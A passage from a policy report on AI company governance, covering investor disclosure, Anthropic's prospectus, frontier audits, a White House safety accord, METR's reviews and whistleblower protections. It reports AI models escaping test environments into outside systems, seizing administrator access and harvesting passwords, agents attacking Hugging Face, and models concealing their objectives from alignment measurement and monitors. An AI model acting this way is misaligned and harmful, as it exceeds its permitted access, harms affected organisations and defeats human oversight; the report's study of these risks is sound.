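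Companies would object that such a notice would show competitors how far ahead they are and alert foreign spies to something worth stealing, but they already reveal this when it benefits them. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased "research" version of Claude. That disclosed the model's existence and revealed more about its abilities to rivals and intelligence agencies than a list of missing safeguards would.

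The worry that notices would speed up the race is harder to answer. A developer that learns a rival has crossed a threshold may cut its own testing to catch up. Regulators could receive the notice at once and publish it three months later, which would reduce the effect. They would need the power to publish sooner if the model escaped or the company refused to fix a serious problem, because after three months staff may already have replaced the model with a stronger one.

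## What investors are told

American securities law is much older than any AI safety law, and it covers some of the same facts. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe the risks of the investment, and its directors may have to pay damages if the description misleads buyers. Anthropic wrote such a description for its stock market listing in November 2026. The statements in it about the dangers of Anthropic's models probably carry more legal risk than anything in the company's system cards.

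### How securities disclosure works

A company that wants to list its shares files a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Once listed, it files annual and quarterly reports and sends shareholders a proxy statement before they vote. The prospectus and the annual report must describe "risk factors", the main things that could make the shares a bad investment. Since 2010, the proxy statement has had to describe the board's role in overseeing risk. That rule doesn't mention AI, so a company can satisfy it with a paragraph about its audit committee.

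What a company must tell investors depends largely on whether a fact is *material*. In 1976 the Supreme Court defined a material fact as one that a reasonable shareholder would very likely consider important. For events that may never happen, judges weigh the probability against the size of the effect on the company. A 1% chance of losing half the value of a $1.75 trillion company is an expected loss of $8.75 billion, which a reasonable investor would want to know about.

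In disclosures to investors, harm to the public counts only through its effect on the company. California's frontier AI law treats certain incidents that cause over $1 billion in damage as catastrophic, but $1 billion is about 0.06% of Anthropic's value when it listed. Investors would still care about such an incident if it drove away customers or led to new regulation. A purely financial investor would lose no more from human extinction than from the company's bankruptcy.

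Companies may also keep quiet about many material facts. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an omission under the main antifraud rule only if it makes another statement misleading. If the company in the hypothetical release were listed, it could probably leave out of its annual report that the chief executive launched a model in violation of the safety committee's condition. But if it had told investors that risky releases need the committee's approval, leaving out the launch could mislead them.

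The rules are strictest for a prospectus. If it is materially false or misleading, buyers who lose money can sue without proving intent to deceive. The company has almost no defence, and its directors, the executives who signed and the banks that sold the shares generally have to show that they investigated with reasonable care. For annual reports, investors normally have to prove intent or recklessness. In a Delaware oversight suit, the shareholder has to prove that the directors acted in bad faith. For up to three years after the listing, Anthropic's directors may therefore face more legal risk from a misleading statement about safeguards in the prospectus than from neglecting the safeguards.

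Companies often get into trouble for describing something that has already happened as a possibility. Facebook warned investors in its 2016 annual report that others might misuse its users' data, although it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The SEC fined the company $100 million in 2019. A federal appeals court later let shareholders sue over the same warning, and in 2024 the Supreme Court left that ruling in place.

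### Anthropic's prospectus

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. They fill 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's filled 38 of more than 250, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Length is a poor guide to danger, though, since the risk factors for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, ran to 50,400 words.

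The most quoted warning is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic attributes this concern to people inside and outside the company. It adds that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" because their goals are badly specified or differ from what people intended, or because they try to preserve themselves.

Other passages in Anthropic's S-1 would be more useful to a director. Anthropic's models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that misbehaving models could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic also acknowledges that models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment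 "may decline". The board relies on those measurements, so if they are getting less reliable, a good test result in next year's board papers will be weaker evidence of alignment than the same result this year.

Anthropic seems to have learned from Facebook's mistake. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a passage saying that the company's safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The words "have been" make it much harder for a shareholder to claim later that Anthropic presented a known failure as only a possibility.

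Anthropic's IPO filing also describes actual failures. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that four of the company's models got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. An error during testing with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. One model, working on a task that could not be completed, found a stored password, took administrator control of a system, collected more passwords and viewed someone's personal data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade oversight. California's AI law might not have required even a confidential report, because nobody was hurt and the models apparently had not deceived their developer. Anthropic told investors about the incidents because they could lead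 to lawsuits and lost customers.

Anthropic expects claims of product liability, negligence, breach of consumer protection law, and failure to warn over what its models say or do. It notes that courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product or a service, which could determine how much it owes. It also discloses that in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission demanded information about product safety and other matters. It says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This matters to victims as well as investors, because compensation beyond the insurance would have to come from the company itself.

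### What Anthropic says safety could cost shareholders

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next base model for more than a month while it strengthened protections against model theft. It warned that similar pauses could postpone revenue and let competitors pull ahead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that training such a model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars.

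Anthropic also campaigns for regulation that could slow its growth, and tells investors so. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company's complaint that regulators have used its disclosures to scrutinise it more closely than "less transparent competitors". If that is right, openness puts a company at a disadvantage unless its competitors must be equally open.

These warnings also help protect the company in court, because a shareholder who sues over a costly six-week delay will have trouble arguing that the risk was not disclosed. Anthropic has also told buyers that its directors must balance shareholders' returns against the public interest. According to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, Anthropic warned them that its governance may make directors and managers hard to replace. People who bought the shares after these disclosures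 accepted those terms, which gives the board some room to act cautiously.

Anthropic also gives investors the opposite warning, that its success depends on having the most capable models and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. If a shareholder loses money after a reckless launch and sues, the company can cite this warning in its defence.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the prospectus. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company, mentioned existential risk only briefly, and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He also points out that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if this fails. Someone who read only the headlines about extinction would miss this plan, which is better evidence of what the company intends to do.

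Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects to the form of the filing, which presents every harm as a cost to Anthropic. The filing mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills, although both are already harming other people. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" that would also cover who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

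Delaware law already requires something slightly similar to a Public Risk Statement. A public benefit corporation must tell its shareholders at least every two years how it has served its public purpose and the people it affects. But the company chooses its own measures of success, and the law does not require it to publish the statement or have anyone audit it. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic's disclosures of this kind describe effort instead of results. Without outside checks, a Public Risk Statement would probably do the same.

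### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI

The larger listed companies have treated AI as a more ordinary business risk. Alphabet has warned since its 2018 annual report that AI products can raise ethical, technological and legal challenges. Microsoft's reports cover flawed algorithms, biased data and harmful output, and Meta's also cover misinformation, copyright and the uncertain results of its spending. Nvidia, the chipmaker, warns that irresponsible use of AI could damage its reputation, but gives far more space to export controls and demand. None of the four described human extinction as a risk to shareholders in their reports up to 2025.

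Under the materiality test, the same model can require less disclosure when a bigger company owns it, even though it isn't necessarily safer. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so an accident at Google DeepMind that would ruin a small developer might barely affect Alphabet's profits. Lawyers tend to copy warnings that have survived a lawsuit, and competitors' reports converge on similar wording.

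As a private company, OpenAI has no duty to publish a prospectus, annual risk factors or a description of its board's role in overseeing risk. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed when it is "not required to make very much public". OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects in 2027. Until then, outsiders depend on voluntary reports, court cases and state safety laws. OpenAI's voluntary account of how its agents attacked Hugging Face is more detailed than most risk factors, but the company chose what to put in it.

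Private companies are still subject to the antifraud rule. If OpenAI misled investors about its safeguards while selling them shares, both the investors and the SEC could sue. The public might not see the misleading statements.

### How many boards say they oversee AI

The accounting firm EY read the 2025 proxy statements and annual reports of 80 companies in the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies by revenue. It found that 48% mentioned AI when describing the board's oversight of risk, up from 16% a year earlier. The share that assigned oversight of AI to a particular board committee rose from 11% to 40%, and the share that mentioned AI in a director's qualifications rose from 26% to 44%.

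ISS-Corporate, which sells governance advice to companies, looked at a broader sample, the S&P 500. In their 2024 proxy statements, a little under a third of those companies disclosed some board oversight of AI or a director with AI expertise. This figure is lower partly because it is a year older and partly because the sample includes smaller companies.

EY's numbers changed faster than boards usually do. Some companies must have given directors new work, but many probably just started describing what their audit committees already did. Both counts also depend on wording. A committee that hears one presentation on AI a year counts the same as one that can halt a launch, and a director may count as an AI expert because she once ran a software company.

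### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders of a listed company can put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting. Most proposals ask for a report or a policy, and the board can ignore the result, although boards usually respond when a proposal wins a majority.

Early shareholder proposals on AI did well for a new subject. In 2024, the American union federation AFL-CIO filed proposals asking Apple and Netflix to report on how they used AI and what ethical guidelines they followed. The proposals won about 37% of the vote at Apple and 43% at Netflix. That December, 36% of the votes at Microsoft backed a report on the risks of how the company obtained data to train AI.

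The results in 2025 were weaker. In May, Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders heavily rejected a proposal for a committee of independent directors to oversee AI risk. In December, a proposal at Microsoft to assess whether the company's human rights checks could stop customers from misusing its AI and cloud services won about 26% of the vote. None of these proposals was about losing control of a model, and only Berkshire's would have changed a board.

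Before the 2026 proxy season, the SEC made it easier for companies to leave shareholder proposals off the ballot. In November 2025, its staff announced that they would stop ruling on most requests to exclude them. A company could instead exclude a proposal by stating that it had a reasonable basis for doing so. A proposal's absence from a 2026 ballot is therefore not good evidence that shareholders had lost interest.

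Founder control hides how outside shareholders vote. In 2024 a proposal that Meta report on misinformation from generative AI got about 17% of all votes, of which Mark Zuckerberg held roughly 60%. If he voted against it, the 17% came from the other 40%, so at least two-fifths of the other shareholders' votes were in favour. At Anthropic, a proposal the founders opposed would fail even if every other vote supported it. Companies with founder control should publish the outside vote separately. Outsiders can estimate it, but a director would find an official figure harder to dismiss.

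Large investors often follow voting advice from two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis. ISS generally judges AI proposals case by case. Under a policy introduced for 2025, Glass Lewis normally does not penalise directors for weak oversight of AI, but it may recommend voting against them if poor oversight has caused shareholders material harm. Waiting for harm is late for a frontier developer, because the first serious accident may be the one that investors most wanted the board to prevent. The policy also leaves out accidents that hurt only people who are not shareholders.

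Fund managers differ widely in their support for shareholder proposals. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has said since 2023 that boards should understand and oversee their companies' use of AI, and it voted for the Apple proposal. Vanguard, one of the largest shareholders in most American companies, supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals it considered in the United States in 2024. BlackRock supported about 4% of such proposals worldwide. A proposal on AI safety is therefore unlikely to win a majority at a big company unless these two firms change how they vote.

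### False claims about AI

Regulators have mostly pursued companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, a practice known as AI washing. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. In January 2025 the SEC imposed no fine on Presto Automation, a listed company, after finding that it had misled investors about an AI system for taking drive-through orders, most of which needed human help.

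In a more serious case, prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud in April 2025. He had raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases, when according to prosecutors the automation rate was effectively zero and contract workers completed them by hand. Nate was private, so the case also shows that fraud law applies to companies that aren't publicly traded.

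Shareholders have sued too. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that tracks securities class actions, counted 15 AI-related cases in 2024, up from 7 in 2023, and another 12 in the first half of 2025. One accused Apple of overstating how soon its assistant, Siri, would get new AI features.

These cases concern capability, but regulators have used the same law against false statements about physical safety. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million, and its former chief executive Dennis Muilenburg paid $1 million, to settle SEC charges that they misled investors about the 737 MAX after the crashes. In 2023 the mining company Vale paid $55.9 million to settle similar charges about the safety of its dams, one of which collapsed in Brazil in 2019, killing 270 people. An AI developer could face a similar case if it told investors that its safeguards had passed a test when they had failed it.

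Judges often dismiss suits over statements such as "Safety is our highest priority" because no reasonable investor would rely on them. A specific claim such as "We test every model before staff use it" is much easier to challenge in court, since one internal email could disprove it. Companies therefore face the least legal risk when they promise safety in terms nobody can check, so regulators who want specific statements will have to require them.

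### Does a stock market listing make a developer safer?

A listing brings in more people who can catch a false statement. SEC staff question a prospectus before the company can sell shares, and they normally publish the correspondence no sooner than 20 business days after the offering takes effect. Anthropic's correspondence would therefore be published in mid-December 2026 at the earliest. Analysts then compare each quarter's account with the last one, and lawyers look for contradictions whenever the share price falls sharply.

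Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because its founders hold more than half the general vote. It is therefore exempt from the requirements to have a majority of independent directors and fully independent committees for pay and nominations, but it must still have an independent audit committee.

Some evidence suggests that pressure from the stock market makes workplaces more dangerous. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, found that injury rates were 5% to 15% higher at companies that met or only just beat analysts' profit forecasts, apparently because managers cut safety spending or pushed staff harder to meet them. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that injuries fell after private equity firms bought listed companies and took them off the stock market. Workplace injuries are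 an imperfect comparison for AI accidents, which could harm anyone, but managers at AI companies might cut testing under the same pressure.

Anthropic's investors cannot vote the founders out over a delay, but the company's financial obligations could still discourage one. It has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and some minimum payments are due regardless of demand for its products. It warns that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. A long pause would cut its revenue while many of these payments remained due.

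Twelve days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the company was delaying training by at least six weeks to make sure the model met safety standards. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, and the delay is some evidence against that. But Anthropic had just raised a very large sum and had not yet reported a quarter as a listed company. A similar delay after two bad quarters, with a competitor ahead, would be much stronger evidence that a listed developer can put safety first.

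## Checking company statements: auditors, evaluators and staff

In December 2026 Anthropic told the public that it was delaying a model's training until the model met safety standards. Outsiders will learn mainly from Anthropic whether the model met them. Outside auditors, outside evaluators and Anthropic employees could tell them more, but all of these people depend on the company for access, and many for income.

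### Auditing controls and testing models

Auditors check a company's controls and evaluators mostly test its models, so a developer can pass one check and fail the other.

Suppose the company in the hypothetical release has a rule that staff outside the model team must make 1,000 attempts to get past the safeguards and file the result the same evening. An auditor finds that they did this for every model and gives the company a clean report. But all the attempts were in English, and the safeguards don't work in Korean. An evaluator who tried other languages would find the problem within a day.

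Suppose an evaluator tests the release version in twenty languages and the safeguards hold. She has no reason to suspect that forty employees have been using a version without safeguards since February, but an auditor would find those employees on the list of waivers.

Auditors also need criteria. Financial auditors have accounting standards, but an auditor of a frontier developer mostly has the developer's own safety framework, and sometimes a choice of frameworks. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. An auditor who used only that document could give Anthropic a clean report without examining how its staff use unreleased models.

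### What a frontier audit would examine

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should verify a company's safety and security claims and also judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Several of them work for groups that test models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but also stand to gain more work if companies adopt the proposal.

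The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended harmful behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including internal deployment, information security and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can do harm without being released to the public and testing a model reveals little about who can copy it. When reviewing safety decisions, an auditor could find out whether directors received the testers' report or only a summary.

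Auditors would need access to the inside of the models, the training process, governance records, staff for interviews, and records of how the company divides its computing power. The computing records would let them check promises such as the one OpenAI made in 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Fortune reported the next year, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to that amount.

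Developers will worry about leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from other industries, such as letting only some auditors see the most sensitive material, on company premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise documents that are too sensitive to share.

An audit of an AI developer also goes out of date faster than a financial audit. Brundage and colleagues point out that a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when one of those assumptions stops being true. For example, if an auditor had approved OpenAI's monitoring system on the assumption that it covered all testing of new models, that approval would have lapsed when staff did not use the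 system for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Report mainly on a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
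| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | The proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and verify more claims directly | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

No audit available today could therefore rule out that a developer had deliberately misled its auditor. This problem is limited, because most known safety failures at AI developers look like oversights, such as a badly configured test environment or a warning that nobody passed on. An AAL-2 audit would give an honest company a fair chance of catching those.

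The evidence that outside checks help is stronger for testing models than for auditing companies. Brundage and colleagues cite government institutes in Britain and the United States that tested models before release and found problems, which the developers then fixed. For company-wide audits, they rely on evidence from other industries because hardly anyone has tried one at a frontier developer.

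### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term President Trump has adopted for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump also signed.

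The text is about a page long and has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its main passages. Each company should:

1. set up "robust internal controls" that track what its models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and in use, and make sure the models do not hack other systems
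2. "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
3. "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended"
4. give an "independent committee of the board of directors" the job of overseeing all this, receiving reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and making sure the company fixes what they find

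The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, whose chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan and timeline by 31 December 2026. Have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. |
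| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026. |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026. No date for finishing the work. |
| Board committee | "Aim" to meet and review compliance by 31 January 2027. |

The auditors may start work a month before the company has set the standards they are supposed to check. The board committee could also hold its first meeting before the auditors have found anything, and directors would then hear mostly from management.

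The wording of the third commitment is a bigger problem. Controls "operate as intended" if they do what the company wanted, so a developer that intended to test only in English could pass. The accord also lets companies choose between an auditor and an evaluator, although these do different jobs, so a company could hire a firm to attack its newest model for two weeks and never show anyone how it makes release decisions.

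Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that the administration had announced no way of enforcing it. Semafor's report on the deadlines, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls it nonbinding. In October, however, the task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

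A large developer could make the four commitments enforceable by writing them into its published safety framework, because it would then break California law by ignoring them. Anthropic would also take a legal risk if it told investors that an independent auditor had checked its controls when the auditor had looked at only a few of them.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web.

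### Who is independent, who pays and who sees the findings

Defenders of the accord mostly present it as a first step. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was not "the only thing we will ever do". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks sounded more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. The accord has also moved faster than Congress, with deadlines for the companies nine weeks after signing, and its text allows for the commitments to become law later.

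Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects the whole approach. Duball quotes his view that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm.

Avani Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*) makes the narrower objection that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what makes them independent or how they should handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's controls could then assess them. Two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality, and their customers could not tell the difference. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules would bring it business, but she is right that the accord leaves these requirements undefined.

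The board committee's independence is also doubtful. Zuckerberg can replace Meta's directors and Musk can replace SpaceX's, so committee members there would be independent of management only as long as the chief executive tolerates it.

The EU's Digital Services Act has much more specific rules for the largest online platforms, such as Facebook and YouTube, than the White House accord has for AI companies. Each platform must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor cannot have sold the platform other services on the same subject in the previous twelve months, cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must publish the auditor's report, apart from confidential passages.

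Under those rules, the platform still pays its own auditor. In 2018 the German firm TÜV SÜD certified a Vale dam in Brazil as stable, a few months before its fatal collapse. One of the firm's engineers had complained in an email about pressure from Vale to sign.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

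Frontier developers could pay into a similar fund, and a regulator or the task force could assign the auditors. Random assignment would help less here because few firms are qualified, and a judgement about a company's safety is much harder to repeat than a measurement of smoke. Fixed fees and repeat checks would still help. Brundage and colleagues want companies to disclose their financial ties to auditors and to use standard contracts, so that they cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

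Under the accord, only the company needs to see the findings. Keeping findings private can be justified because staff speak more freely to an auditor who will not publish what they say, and publishing some findings would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary to everyone else. The summary should at least name the auditor and state what the audit covered, what it left out and how many serious problems remain.

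AI developers should also have to announce when an auditor leaves. American listed companies must disclose within four business days that their financial auditor has resigned or been dismissed, along with any recent disagreements. Under the same rule, an AI developer that got rid of an auditor that criticized it would at least attract attention.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic published its second report on the risks of its models, *Risk Report* (2026), which also covers an unreleased model called Model 2. The company argues that a catastrophe from misaligned models is unlikely. It thinks the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities and probably do not have seriously harmful goals that it has missed. It also thinks that if they did have such goals, its safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*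 (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its first report. Anthropic also disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked the argument in that section for METR. They saw nothing beyond the internal version of the report, which includes material that the public version omits, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

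Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

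METR agreed with Anthropic, but the most important point for a director is whether the models' safety depends on their limited capabilities or on good safeguards. If it depends on limited capabilities, each more capable model is less safe than the last unless the safeguards improve too. Good safeguards would still offer some protection as capabilities grow.

The public report also made Anthropic look better than the internal one did. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But readers of the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much if METR had not told them that the withheld evidence was less favorable.

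In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's first report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. It concluded that the section's evidence did not support Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

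In September Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and said Anthropic would do so at once. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that from 15 October six METR staff could use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, with company hardware and desks. Anthropic also gave up its veto over publication of their risk analysis.

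METR, which had more access, was more concerned about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic could no longer block METR's conclusions, but it could still redact confidential information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a serious reason, because evidence of how a company speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. METR could disclose how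 far its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders therefore know how much they have to take on trust, although they cannot judge the redacted evidence themselves.

An evaluator can also be useful before it finds anything. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records for cases where its models had broken into outside systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while collecting material for METR, the company noticed records that the search had missed, and that these contained a fourth case. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Without METR's request, Anthropic might have continued to report only three cases.

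The blogger SE Gyges, the harshest critic of the arrangement, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with similar ties might have to decline an audit. A bank cannot remove the officials whom regulators place inside it, which weakens Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to those officials.

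In METR's defence, it has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public. It also says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free model access and computing credits. Few people understand frontier models well enough to review them, and most of these know one another, so a strict rule on friendships might exclude nearly everyone who could do the work. However, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews. This may be because the risk was low each time. The relationship will face a harder test when METR thinks the risk is high and Anthropic should stop using a model.

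Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment, in February and March 2026, of the risk that AI agents inside developers would operate beyond human control (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). If evaluators have the same access to several companies, they can compare them, and a company that refuses access has to explain why it did so when its competitors did not.

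### Laws that require outside evaluators

Few laws require frontier developers to give outside evaluators access. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an outside evaluation. Both require developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and, when they release a model, the extent to which evaluators were involved. A company that used none could comply by disclosing that.

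The EU's Code of Practice has the strongest rule. Companies that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is about as safe as another that has already been through the process, or the company looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and could not find one. The second exception may apply often while there are so few qualified evaluators. The EU's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, which is a more reliable check because the company cannot choose the evaluator.

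California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, and the FRONTIER Act, still before Congress, would also require them. The White House accord partly overlaps with these bills, so companies may argue that a law is now unnecessary. That argument would be stronger if the first auditors' findings were public.

### Reports from staff

Employees already have the access that auditors must negotiate for. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being dismissed, pushed out or given significantly different duties.

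California's SB 53 is meant to protect staff who report dangers. Large developers must give staff an internal channel to report anonymously a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation, and must share these reports and its responses with officers and directors each quarter. Staff can also report to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

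The quarterly rule could make a difference. If the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives before the Hugging Face attack had used the anonymous channel instead, the directors should have received their complaint and management's answer within about three months. That might still have been too late, and the board might have agreed with the executives, but the directors could not have claimed afterwards that they were unaware of the complaint.

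The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or respond to the risk of critical safety incidents. This includes safety testers but excludes contractors, as well as an engineer on another team who happens to see agents exchanging messages on a server. Anonymity is also weak in a small team, where perhaps only four people could have made a complaint about a particular test.

The EU's AI Office opened a channel in November 2025 for reporting breaches of the AI Act anonymously in any official EU language. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected people who report such breaches from retaliation at work. It also requires companies with at least 50 workers to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and respond to it within three months. Someone working in San Francisco can report a model sold in Europe to the AI Office, but European employment law will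 probably not protect her from being fired for it.

Federal law protects AI staff who report problems only in certain situations. Employees of listed companies have been protected since 2002 when they report suspected fraud against shareholders, so an Anthropic employee would be safer complaining that the company had misled investors about a safeguard than complaining about the safeguard alone. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in 2025, would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also cover contractors, and employees who won their cases could get their jobs back with double their lost pay. Companies could not use employment contracts to waive these rights.

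### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

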